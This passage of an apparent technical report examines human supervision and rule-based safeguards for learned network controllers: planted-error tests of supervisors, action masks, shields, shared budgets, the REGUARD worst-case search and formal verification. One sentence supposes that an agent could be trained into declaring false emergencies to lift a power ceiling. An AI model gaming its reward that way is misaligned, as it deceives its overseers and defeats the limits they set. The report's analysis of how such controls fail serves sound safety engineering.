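The Patriot programme provides little proof that practising takeovers, an obvious remedy, worked. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootings to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley writes that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. In 2005 and 2006 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory watched a unit train on a new version of the software. The unit completed the training events, but individuals and crews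 were not meeting their performance objectives. A record of completed exercises is therefore poor evidence that operators can take over.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the laboratory recommended more than extra drills. It also called for redesigning the automation for effective operator control and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs. Both matter, because practice cannot make up for having too little time to act. Richard and colleagues report that in studies of remote supervision, the time available is consistently among the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, and often matters more than experience.

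Mitchell and colleagues also propose pauses before important approvals, rotation of supervisors and training in the signs of fatigue. They base these ideas on earlier automation research, but their position paper does not test them on people supervising agents.

Planted errors are bad actions shown on the supervisor's screen that the network does not carry out. They might keep supervisors alert, but the evidence is thin. In the programming study, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only 18 people contributed to this comparison, but it suggests that the extra vigilance can fade within a single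 task.

Planted errors are a more convincing test of a supervisor than a record of approvals, because the organisers know that the planted actions are bad. If a supervisor stops 12 of 20 planted power increases, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 81 per cent. Repeating the test while a jammer slows the reports would show how much the catch rate changes in the conditions that matter. If the rate is too low for an action that could reveal a unit's position, the network needs a safeguard that does not depend on the supervisor noticing.

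## Rules that block or replace an agent's action

Ray also suggests the rule-based override, a fixed, readable rule with a condition and a response, such as "if a node is within 3 kilometres of a known listening post, keep its transmit power at or below 1 watt". Software checks the condition before the action takes effect, so nobody has to notice the danger within the veto window, though someone has to anticipate it and write the rule beforehand.

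This definition excludes penalties in the reward, which can discourage an action but do not block it. It also excludes a second learned model that could veto the first one's actions, because nobody could read that model to find out what it will block.

### Which decisions are critical

Four questions can show whether a decision is critical:

1. Can the network undo the action's effects, and not only the setting, within a few seconds?
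2. How many nodes does the action affect?
3. Could it expose a unit to the enemy?
4. Could it weaken or cut the channel through which the supervisor watches and commands the agents?

An action is critical if its effects last too long, if it affects too many nodes, or if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. A commander has to set the limits, such as 10 seconds and three nodes.

| Action | Reversibility | Nodes affected | Exposure | Supervisor's channel | Result |
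|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one route | The old route can return within a second | Usually a few | Only if the new relay is near the enemy | Only if commands use that route | Usually routine |
| Raising power | The setting is reversible, but a revealed position is not | One, plus neighbours that suffer interference | Yes, if an enemy can hear it | Usually no effect | Critical near the enemy |
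| Isolating a host (a computer on the network) | Reconnecting is easy, but interrupted work may be lost | Everyone who uses the host | Usually none | At risk if the host runs the supervisor's console | Depends on the host |
| Disabling the command link | Someone may have to visit the nodes | All nodes behind the link | None, and silence may hide them | Cut | Always critical |

The type of action is often not enough to determine whether the rules should block or replace it. A route change that is routine on one path is critical on the path that carries the supervisor's commands. The rules therefore need an up-to-date map of the network and a list of protected hosts and links.

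Disabling the command link is the clearest case of an action that a rule should block, because the order to restore the link would have to be sent over it. But a permanent ban could be a mistake, since agents should stop obeying a supervisor's station if an enemy captures it. A rule could instead allow a disconnection that ends automatically after a minute, or require approval from a second station.

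A broad definition of "critical" can also send a person too many requests to review. If 1 per cent of the 20 agents' combined 72,000 actions per hour were critical, a person would receive a request every 5 seconds, so automatic limits have to handle most of these actions.

### Masks, shields and budgets

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A typical policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The mask replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, so the action's probability becomes zero. Suppose four actions have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a rule bars the first. The remaining three probabilities add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives new probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

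Masking an action leaves the agent's preferences among the remaining actions unchanged, so it does not make the agent more careful. If the mask bars full power on channel 1 and the agent's next preference is full power on channel 2, the mask can double the chance of full power on channel 2. To prevent this, the rule should bar full power on every channel.

A mask can also shape what an agent learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that a common family of training methods still works with a mask, and shows that the mask removes the learning signal for the scores of forbidden actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) treats masking as a way to build human knowledge into training. However, the agent learns nothing about whether the forbidden actions are good or bad,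 so lifting the mask later is risky.

A simple mask that checks only the immediate effect of an action can miss actions that make later harm unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their solution is a shield, which engineers build in four steps:

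1. They write the safety requirement in formal logic.
2. They write a simplified model of the environment that covers everything the environment might do.
3. Software treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can always avoid a violation, whatever the environment does.
4. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

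Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve cannot close again for three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres could add 6 litres in that time and overflow the tank. A mask that checked only the next second would allow this, since the tank still has room for one more second of water.

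A radio network can have the same problem. Suppose an enemy needs 15 seconds of strong signal to locate a node, and a high-power message takes 10 seconds and cannot stop halfway. A rule that checks only the exposure so far would let a node that has been exposed for 9 seconds start the message, bringing the total to 19. A shield would forbid starting the message once the node had been exposed for 5 seconds.

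A shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or come after it and replace unsafe choices. The second arrangement works with an already trained policy. But the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay on. They also suggest letting the agent rank its choices so the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

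When a rule blocks an agent's action, the choice of replacement matters as much as the block. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes replacing an unsafe action with any safe one from projecting it onto the closest safe one. If an agent requests 8 watts under a 2-watt limit, projection gives it 2 watts, while a replacement rule might return it to a default of 0.5 watts. Both methods need a model of which actions are safe, and the survey notes that no method can prove safety without one.

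Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the model. If the model allows for a listening post anywhere, the shield will forbid high power everywhere.

A budget limits a total, such as the number of hosts that agents may take offline in one episode. Budgets are useful for harms that are acceptable occasionally but damaging when they add up. Agents that share a budget need a shared count of what they have used and another way to decide which uses are worthwhile.

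### Budgets for simulated cyber defenders

The most detailed test of such budgets comes from cyber defence. *CAGE Challenge 4* is a contest set in a simulated defence-industry enterprise network, with no radio links or transmit power. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, a group that includes defence laboratories in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, designed it to test teams of learned defenders. They describe it in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025). Five defenders protect the network from a scripted attacker for 500 steps. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

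Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, gave the five defenders three shared budgets per episode, which together make up a "safety contract":

- **Downtime:** at most 50 restorations, each of which takes a host offline while the defender returns it to a clean state.
- **False alarms:** at most 10 restorations with no visible sign of an attack.
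- **Firewall changes:** at most 20 orders to block or allow traffic between parts of the network.

Silva chose these numbers to test the method, and says that a real organisation would have to set its own.

The training method attaches a price, λ, to each kind of cost. An action with a high expected cost has to bring enough security benefit to be worth the price. After each batch of episodes, the price changes:

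new λ = max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average cost − budget))

If defenders average 355 restorations against a budget of 50, the penalty per restoration rises by 0.01 × 305 = 3.05. If they average 15.5, it falls by about 0.35. A separate guard blocks further restorations once the budget runs out.

The most constrained version uses only these two safeguards. The fuller version also shows the defenders how much of each budget remains, gives extra weight to the worst episodes, keeps a running estimate of the attacker's behaviour, and predicts how an intrusion would spread after each possible action.

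| Defenders | Restorations per episode | Episodes over the downtime budget | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Random valid actions | 426 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Simple hand-written rules | 116 | 100% | −8,124 |
| Learned, no budgets | 355 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Learned, most constrained | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| Learned, fuller version | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

The budgets cut downtime violations from every episode to 2 in 600. Two longer runs gave a similar rate, 0.7 per cent, and no violations occurred in 120 episodes on unfamiliar network layouts.

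The budgets made security much worse. The most constrained defenders scored about 3,000 points worse than the same design without budgets, and the fuller version about 4,200 points worse. Silva argues that this trade-off is necessary, because an organisation could not deploy a defender that breaks its downtime limit every time. But doing nothing scored better than both constrained versions and never breaks the limit, so on these two measures an organisation would be better off without the constrained defenders.

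Other results suggest that a defender can stay within a downtime budget without losing so much performance. Rice and colleagues counted restorations by two published defenders, the same two whose losses rose sixfold against a more destructive attacker. H-MARL Expert, which was not trained on any budget, averaged 37 restorations per episode, below Silva's limit of 50, and scored −136. KEEP averaged 77 and scored −187. Some H-MARL Expert episodes may have exceeded 50, since 37 is an average, and the comparison does not cover Silva's other two budgets.

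Silva's defenders were probably undertrained, because each main run had only 200 episodes. According to a comment in KEEP's training code, improvement stops at around 50,000. The price rule may also have made the defenders too cautious, since it takes about nine batches at 15.5 restorations to undo the price increase from one batch at 355.

The violation rates in the table cover only downtime. Silva also ran 100 episodes in which a learned predictor screened the fuller version's actions for future violations. Downtime violations fell to 5 per cent, but the defenders averaged 105 firewall changes against a budget of 20, which they exceeded in 31 per cent of episodes.

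### The untested human override

Silva describes an override that keeps people in charge of high-stakes decisions. It triggers when confidence in the chosen action is low, the budget is spent, or the state is unfamiliar. In the experiments, each trigger made the defender do nothing for that step, and no person took part.

The test of the "AskHuman" version ran for 30 episodes from a single random seed and used a confidence threshold of zero. Since a probability cannot be below zero, low confidence could never trigger the override. The results were identical to those of another version without this feature, so Silva draws no conclusion about its effect.

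The trigger for unfamiliar states has a similar problem. It compares the predicted risks of several possible actions and fires if their standard deviation exceeds 0.7. But the risks lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation for three or more actions is always below 0.6, and the trigger as published could not fire in those cases. Of the three triggers, only the one for a spent budget clearly worked, and it is an ordinary fixed rule.

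### Overrides that never took effect

An override can also fail after it is triggered. Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE Challenge 4 simulator discards any order sent to a defender that is still carrying out its previous action. Restoring a host takes five steps, so this happens often. The simulator gives no error message and still deducts a point for each discarded restoration.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect with a supervisory rule that was given the true list of hosts the attacker controlled and ordered the defenders to restore them. Against the more destructive attacker, when the rule sent its orders immediately, 60 per cent took effect on KEEP and 36 per cent on H-MARL Expert. When it waited until the defender was free, 99 per cent took effect on both. Waiting improved the average score by 173 points for KEEP and 316 points for H-MARL Expert.

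Rice and colleagues at first concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct. Its defenders had been busy more often when orders arrived, and most of the difference disappeared once the orders arrived at the right time. A log of the orders sent would not have shown this, which is another reason for agents to confirm each order they carry out.

The same fault may affect Silva's figures. The defenders' observations did not show whether they were busy, so some of the restorations counted against the budget may never have happened.

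Adding a rule to a finished policy may also work less well than training with the rule in place. Rice and colleagues trained versions of KEEP with and without a check that stops busy defenders from acting, then tested them all with the check on. After 400 training updates, those trained with the check averaged −458, compared with −708 for those trained without it. The comparison covers only four pairs of training runs.

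### Would rules alone be enough?

People who have to write rules to keep an agent safe could perhaps write rules for the whole job and do without the agent. The contest strongly supports this objection, since the best hand-written entry scored −113 and the best learned one, KEEP, scored −193. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents KEEP and reports that it finished fifth overall. The 80-point gap is too large to be chance, since Rice and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 6 points for KEEP's average over 100 episodes.

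Hand-written rules also explain part of the success of later learned systems. H-MARL Expert, published after the contest, uses an expert's rule to choose among learned skills. It scored −130, which would have put it third, while a version that also learned how to choose scored −182. Another system, HC-MARL, scored −146 with a mask based on signs of compromise and −389 without it.

But good rules are hard to write. Silva attributes the success of the best contest entries to careful filtering of alerts, selective restoration and traffic rules suited to each phase of the mission. Silva's own simple rules, which restored a host after every alert about a malicious process, scored worse than random actions.

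The usual reply to the objection is that rules miss cases nobody foresaw. The contest could not test this well because it ranked entries against a scripted attacker that came with the simulator, so teams could study the attacker before writing their rules. A real enemy can change tactics in response to the rules. But the reply is only partly convincing, because learned defenders also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, as the sixfold losses show.

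Combining learned controllers with rules can help. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, when the supervisory rule waited until the defenders were free, it recovered 67 per cent of KEEP's extra losses against the more destructive attacker and 59 per cent of H-MARL Expert's. But a defender that used only rules, with the same perfect knowledge of the attacker's position, did better still. The advantage seems to have come mainly from that knowledge, which no real defender would have.

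The best argument for keeping the agent in a tactical network is that limits are much easier to write than complete instructions. An officer can write "no more than 1 watt in this valley" in a few seconds, but nobody can easily specify the best channel, route and power for 20 moving nodes under every pattern of jamming. Rules can set the limits while the agent chooses within them, and engineers can add rules as testing uncovers failures. But where a fixed method does the job equally well, there is little reason to accept the risks of a learned one.

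### Two rules that conflict

Suppose one rule limits power to 1 watt near a listening post, and another requires every node carrying a medical evacuation request to keep its link to the gateway. If the link needs 3 watts, no action satisfies both rules. Two separate masks would together remove every action, so the remaining probabilities would add up to zero and the rescaling step would divide by zero.

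Engineers can find such conflicts before deployment. Alshiekh and colleagues call a set of requirements unrealisable if no controller can satisfy it, and any shield their method builds always leaves at least one action available. Even without a full shield, software can check combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have only 1,024 combinations, and checking them all also catches conflicts that appear only when three or more rules apply at once.

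A commander has to rank the rules in advance, because detecting a conflict between them does not determine which should take priority. The evacuation request might come first for a patrol that the enemy has already found, and concealment for one still in hiding. A default of "do nothing" does not guarantee concealment, because the node may keep transmitting at its current power.

### False sensor data

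If a rule isolates any host that sends malicious traffic, an enemy can cut off the command post by forging alerts about its server. Fixed rules are especially vulnerable to this kind of attack because they are predictable, and an enemy who works out the condition can trigger the response at will.

Shields have the same weakness. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues applies only while the environment matches the model and the shield receives correct observations. If a false reading shows 50 litres in a tank that contains 97, the shield will allow the valve to open. A forged position report could make a node appear far from a listening post and raise the node's power limit.

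Alerts can be unreliable even without forgery. Rice and colleagues tested a rule that kept a host flagged after an alert until a defender cleaned it. Only about 28 per cent of the flagged hosts were compromised at any given time, and the flags covered about half of all compromised hosts. The simulator is designed to include false alarms from ordinary users.

Requiring two independent sources to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If each source has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real attack, requiring both gives a 0.25 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 64 per cent chance of detection. This may be worthwhile for isolating a command server but not for isolating an ordinary laptop.

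Some limits don't depend on sensor data. For example, a rule could forbid agents to isolate more than two hosts an hour without a person's approval, which would limit the damage from forged alerts, whatever their content.

### A rule that blocks the only rescue

A power ceiling protects a hidden patrol, but it could also stop the patrol from calling for help when only a strong signal will get through. A budget can also block a needed action once it runs out. If the defenders without budgets in Silva's study had restored hosts at a steady rate, they would have used up a budget of 50 restorations in about 70 of the 500 steps. A guard would then have blocked every restoration for the remaining 430 or so, even of the most important server. An attacker could use up the budget by setting off alarms on unimportant hosts.

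A commander could reserve 10 of the 50 restorations for a short list of essential hosts, so that routine alarms can use only 40. A person could also have the authority to increase the budget, but that brings back the problem of reaching the person in time.

For the patrol, a rule could lift the power ceiling for 30 seconds when someone sends an authenticated emergency message. The agent should not be able to declare the emergency itself, because if high power increases its reward, training could teach it to declare false emergencies to get a stronger signal.

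### Twenty permitted power increases

Suppose 20 nodes transmit at half a watt each, with a ceiling of 1 watt per node. A jammer starts up and all 20 double their power. Each node stays within the rule, but the total rises from 10 watts to 20, making the unit much easier to detect. Each increase also adds interference, which may lead neighbouring nodes to raise their own power.

A limit on total power addresses the right danger, but it works only if the agents do not all claim the same spare power. If 20 nodes each use half a watt, a limit of 14 watts leaves 4 watts spare, enough for eight nodes to double their power. But if all 20 check the total at the same moment, each finds 4 watts available and adds half a watt, which brings the total to 20 watts.

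Silva's guard appears to have the same gap. It checks the remaining budget before each step and subtracts what was used afterwards, so with one restoration left, all five defenders could each restore a host at once and bring the total to 54. This may help explain how the fuller version broke the downtime limit in 13.8 per cent of episodes despite the guard.

Dividing the spare power equally in advance avoids the problem and needs no communication, but gives each node only 0.2 watts, which may be too little to help any of them. A coordinator could instead issue eight permits of half a watt each to the nodes that need them most. This uses the power better but fails if jamming cuts off the coordinator. A commander could combine the two methods by giving permits in advance to the two relays most likely to lose contact, and letting the coordinator issue the other six for 30 seconds at a time.

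## Searching for a controller's worst failures and writing rules against them

Testing a controller before deployment can reveal dangers that no rule yet covers, but the average test score hides rare failures. Suppose a controller scores 90 in 999 test runs and 5 in one. Its average is 89.9, so it ranks above a rival that scores 89 every time. That ranking is useful only while the conditions that caused the low score stay as rare as they were in the tests, and an enemy who discovers those conditions can create them every day.

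Looking for the lowest score is a poor remedy, because some conditions defeat every method. In a network that jamming has made hopeless, a controller may score 20 when the best available method scores 22. In a usable network, the same controller may score 40 when the best available method scores 90. The first score is lower, but the second is much better evidence of a fault. Regret measures the difference:

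regret = score of the best available method − score of the controller, under the same conditions

The regret is 2 in the hopeless network and 50 in the usable one.

### How REGUARD searches for failures

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) present REGUARD, a Princeton University system that searches for conditions with high regret and then writes rules against the failures it finds. They tested it on three learned controllers for civilian systems, none of which controls a radio or faces an enemy. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data so that it doesn't overload a link (congestion control), and Park distributes jobs among ten servers (load balancing).

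The search works as follows:

1. Engineers define which conditions are feasible, for example by setting a maximum bandwidth, a maximum rate of packet loss, or a limit on how quickly capacity can change.
2. An outer search builds a sequence of conditions within those limits, one step at a time. For Sage, it can vary the link's bandwidth, delay and loss.
3. An inner comparison runs the controller and several standard methods through the same sequence, each in its own copy of the network. The standard method with the highest score becomes the reference.
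4. The outer search receives the regret as its reward. It is itself a reinforcement learner, so it gradually gets better at producing conditions that the controller handles badly and the reference handles well.

Sage's references are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, three hand-written congestion control methods. Park's are simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest. For Pensieve, REGUARD tries every sequence of quality settings for the next few pieces of video, using bandwidths that the search has already fixed. No real controller knows the future bandwidth, so part of Pensieve's regret comes from being unable to predict it.

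### How much worse the worst failure could be

The search may miss the worst failure. Hè and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be:

worst regret ≤ regret found + ε + δ

Here ε is the search error, the gap between the regret the search found and the highest regret it could have measured. δ is the reference error, the number of points by which the reference falls short of the best method under the worst conditions.

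Suppose the worst feasible conditions have a regret of 65, but the reference scores 10 points below the best method there. The measured regret would then be 55. If the search stops within 5 points of the highest regret it could measure, it will return a case with a measured regret of at least 50. Conversely, if it returns a case with a measured regret of 50 and both error figures are correct, no feasible case can have a regret above 65.

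Engineers seldom know the two errors. The proof assumes that the search gets within ε of its target, and Hè and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that any particular learning algorithm will do so. A regret of 50 is therefore good evidence that the worst case is at least that bad, but 65 is a reliable upper bound only if independent evidence supports the 5 and the 10. "Best" also means the best within the class of methods the engineers chose to consider.

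### Turning the comparisons into rules

REGUARD next compares what the controller and the reference did in the high-regret cases. Where the reference did much better, REGUARD labels the controller's situation "back off" if the controller was too aggressive or "push harder" if it was too cautious. It labels unclear cases "abstain". A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict these labels, using thresholds taken from normal traffic.

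One of Sage's rules raises the sending rate when packet loss is in the top 5 per cent of normal readings, delay is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. An overloaded link usually has long queues, which cause long delays. Heavy loss with a short delay therefore suggests that the link has room and that Sage has slowed down too much.

The corrections are bounded. For Sage, a rule moves the controller's action by a fixed step and keeps it within the usual range. For Pensieve and Park, the rules work much like an action mask, and REGUARD picks the approved action that the controller ranks highest. If no rule matches, the controller's action goes ahead unchanged.

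Engineers can then repeat the search against the protected controller. In each round, REGUARD learns a complete new set of rules from all the cases found so far, which avoids conflicts between old rules and later patches.

### Results for video, congestion control and load balancing

| Controller | Gap on normal traffic | Gap in conditions found | Gap removed in first round | Gap found after three rounds |
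|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 85.0% | 1.24 (log scale) |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |

Hè and colleagues summarise the failures as a loss of 43 to 64 per cent of achievable performance, but that range comes from Park and Sage. Each point on Pensieve's scale is a factor of ten, so its gap was about 5,600 times the normal one. Park's percentage seems to measure extra completion time, because it reached 204 per cent in one case and a controller cannot lose more than 100 per cent of achievable performance. Park's gap started at 33.5 per cent in the three-round experiment, so that is the fairer figure to compare with its final 2.4 per cent.

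In one case, on a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage delivered 94 per cent less data than BBR. Sage was also slow to recover from drops in capacity. When a link returned to 150 megabits per second after a long spell at 5, BBR had more than 1,000 packets in transit again within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to pass 100. Park sent 76 per cent of jobs to a single slow server, compared with 6 per cent on normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle when it made 98 per cent of its decisions. Both problems would have been hard to predict from the small gaps on normal traffic.

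The rules reduced the already small performance gaps on normal traffic by 19 per cent for Pensieve, 33 per cent for Sage and 36 per cent for Park.

The rules also helped, though unevenly, in difficult conditions that other search methods had generated and that REGUARD had not used to write the rules. On two such sets for each controller, they removed 90 and 98.5 per cent of the gap for Sage, 68 and 36 per cent for Park, and 75 and 22 per cent for Pensieve. The 22 per cent figure is less worrying because Pensieve's gap on that set was only about 1.6 times its normal one. Even so, good results on one set of difficult conditions do not guarantee similar results on another.

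Checking the rules was fast enough for all three controllers. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision, and the checks raised its average use of that time from 41 per cent to about 50 per cent. These measurements come from a server with 40 logical processors, and a handheld radio would have much less computing power.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a policy obeys a stated property for every input in a given range. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three learned controllers. The method gives two copies of a policy slightly different inputs and uses a solver to check whether any such pair of inputs could produce unacceptably different actions. The solver proves that no such pair exists, finds one, or reaches its ten-minute limit without an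 answer.

The examples can reveal faults that ordinary tests would probably miss. One controller in the study divides radio capacity among groups of users in a mobile network. When the network was lightly loaded, changing the controller's inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the capacity it allocated from 3 units to 29.

Properties become harder to prove as the input range widens. For the congestion controller Aurora, three solvers proved three properties over 70 per cent of each input's range. Over the full range, two solvers ran out of time and the third found violations of all three properties. Aurora has nine inputs, so 70 per cent of each covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the possible combinations. For Pensieve, the narrower ranges left out the highest and lowest readings, which jamming is most likely to produce.

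A proof about single decisions is also weak evidence of long-term performance. A controller that always chose the same power would pass any test of stability, however badly it served the network. Each action changes what the controller observes next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, explains that checking a neural network on its own cannot show that the whole system stays safe over time. Tools that model the whole feedback loop usually cover a limited number of steps, because their approximation errors grow with each step.

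Some methods avoid this time limit. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes k-induction, which can prove that a system never reaches a bad state by reasoning about k steps from an arbitrary state. *Vancomycert* describes work on aircraft collision avoidance in which engineers first prove that a range of manoeuvres is safe, then prove that the neural network stays within it. Both approaches need a precise model of the system, which is much harder to write for 20 moving radios and a jammer than for two aircraft. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also reports that the leading solvers still cannot handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

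For a first deployment, verification seems best suited to specific properties, such as that the controller never raises power in response to a tiny change in a sensor reading. Designers can make verification easier by choosing a smaller policy. A version of Pensieve with about a quarter as many parameters earned nearly the same reward, and verification left about 45 per cent fewer questions about it unanswered.

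### Random and adversarial testing

Testing needs no mathematical model and can use the real software, but it cannot prove that a failure is absent. Random testing, the simplest kind, did reasonably well compared with REGUARD. It found conditions in which Sage's average gap was 41 per cent, while REGUARD found conditions in which Sage's gap averaged 64 per cent.

Adversarial testing directs the search towards failures. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the congestion control methods built into Linux, running the real code over emulated links. It searches for low scores, as Hè and colleagues describe, and also measures the gap to a reference. It found two problems in Linux, including one in which a sender suddenly slowed to one packet at a time and did not recover during the test.

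Ahmed and colleagues compared 17 standard methods in pairs and found conditions in which each did much worse than at least one other. The methods that supply REGUARD's references therefore have serious weaknesses too. The choice of reference also mattered, since only 6 of the 16 possible references revealed a large weakness in BBR in one set of tests.

Worst cases can also be partly luck. Timing varies between runs, so the largest gap among hundreds of measurements is likely to be an overestimate. Ahmed and colleagues found that this gap shrank on average when they repeated the test, and they now reserve a tenth of the computing time for retesting the most promising cases. A commander who receives a "worst case" from a single run should ask for it to be retested.

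### Retraining as a repair

Retraining a controller on the conditions that caused a failure can make it perform worse in other conditions, because the same parameters determine its behaviour everywhere. When Hè and colleagues retrained the three controllers on difficult conditions, the gap on normal traffic grew by up to 24 per cent for Pensieve, 81 per cent for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage.

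Retraining can work better when the reward includes feedback from a verifier. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) retrained a congestion controller called Orca to follow rules such as not increasing the amount of data in transit when delays are long. At each decision, it divided the possible delays into 50 pieces and counted how many the verifier could certify. The average share certified rose from 14–44 per cent to 54–75 per cent, depending on the rule and the network, which still left between a quarter and nearly half of the pieces uncertified. The longest delays (the 95th percentile) fell by 7 to 78 per cent, while the controller used a similar share of the available bandwidth.

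*Position* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning after deployment, because no simulator can prepare them for everything they will meet. The argument is strong for a battlefield, where conditions change and an enemy adapts. But after each update, the evidence that engineers collected about the previous version applies less well to the new one. Zangooei and colleagues found that some properties they had proved at one stage of Pensieve's training no longer held after more training. An enemy could also corrupt the updates. A first deployment would be safer if engineers kept the policy fixed in the field, retrained it elsewhere on the data it collects, and repeated the searches and proofs before installing the new version.

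### What carries over to a tactical network

A search for regret needs good reference methods, and tactical networks have fewer of them. *Learning to Sail Dynamic Networks* (Galliera, Zaccarini and colleagues, 2023) explains that Cubic treats lost packets as a sign of congestion, so it slows down unnecessarily when a poor radio link caused the loss. Mockets, designed for tactical networks, copes better with loss but shares capacity badly and adapts slowly when capacity changes. The best method can also depend on the equipment. *Transport protocols revisited* (Morelli, 2015) compared four methods on three tactical radios, and Mockets was the best overall on only two.

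The search can miss a serious failure when its references are poor. If a controller scores 40, the best reference scores 42 and a better method could have scored 90, the search measures a regret of 2, although the true regret is 50. It would measure the same regret in a network where no method could score above 42. A simulator could calculate a stronger reference by using the jammer's future movements, as REGUARD does with future bandwidth for Pensieve. But 20 nodes with three power levels each have about 3.5 billion possible combinations at every step, so comparing them all is impractical.

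Any mistake in the reward also carries over into regret, so a search that used Ray's reward would not count a power increase as a failure for revealing a unit's position. The learned rules could make the problem worse. Sage's "push harder" rule sends more data when loss is heavy and delays are short, but a jammer can produce the same readings. Sending more data would then achieve little and give the enemy more transmissions to trace. Someone who understands jamming needs to read every learned rule before the military uses it.

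The simulator must be accurate, because a search for extreme results can turn up errors in the simulator as easily as failures of the controller. REGUARD tested Sage with real networking software on emulated links, but tested Pensieve and Park in simulators. A simulator for tactical networks would also have to represent terrain, movement, interference between nodes and jamming. The digital twin that Ray used to generate emergencies for training would be a good place to run the search, but engineers should reproduce the worst cases on real radios before relying on the rules.

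An intelligent jammer also complicates the comparison. REGUARD tests every method under the same fixed sequence of conditions, which suits a jammer that follows a timetable. But a jammer that switches on when it detects enough power will react differently to each method. For a fair comparison, the engineers would need to keep the jammer's strategy the same and let its transmissions vary.

The hardest problem is an enemy who creates conditions that the engineers excluded as unrealistic. Hè and colleagues give 0.01 per cent as an example of a feasible limit on packet loss, but Galliera and colleagues assumed 3 per cent on an ordinary military radio link, and Ray's simulated jammer destroyed about 80 per cent of packets nearby. The proof about the worst regret does not apply outside the chosen limits. A tactical network's limits should therefore cover what an enemy's equipment can physically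 do, even if nobody has yet seen the enemy do it. Wide limits include many hopeless conditions, but these have low regret, so they will not crowd out the useful findings.

The rules can still take effect outside those limits. A rule that applies to the top 5 per cent of normal loss readings also applies at 80 per cent loss, where nobody has tested its correction. Each correction is small but depends only on the current observation, so repeated corrections can add up. Ten successive increases of 10 per cent would make the sending rate 2.6 times as high. A limit on the total correction would reduce this risk.

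An enemy may also learn how the protection works. Schweitzer, Danilchenko and Stulman (2026), in *Passive Reconnaissance of Routing-Layer Defenses in OLSR-Based MANETs using ML*, simulated mobile radio networks in which an eavesdropper used the traffic to judge whether a particular routing defence was running, with up to 91 per cent accuracy. To trigger a correction on purpose, an enemy would also need to work out the rules' thresholds, which is harder than detecting a defence. REGUARD's later rounds partly test for such attacks, because they search for weaknesses with the rules already in place. A military version could extend them by letting the outer search control a simulated jammer and rewarding it for turning the rules against the network.

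## Detecting situations the controller was not trained for

A rule protects against a failure only if somebody has foreseen it or a search has found it. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch some of the other failures. It raises an alarm when current conditions differ too much from those in the controller's training, so nobody has to predict how they will differ. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026), a roadmap for learned control of mobile networks, argues that controllers should recognise unfamiliar conditions, and that this could trigger more cautious behaviour. However, a controller can do well in unfamiliar conditions and badly in familiar ones, so the detector can raise false alarms and miss real failures.

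### Unfamiliar states, actions and sequences

Detecting inputs unlike those in training requires a precise definition of "unlike". Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the training distribution (or the probability density, for continuous measurements). Then x is out-of-distribution at level c if p(x) < c. Someone has to choose c, because there is no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In practice, p(x) is rarely known, so detectors use a substitute, such as the distance from x to the training data.

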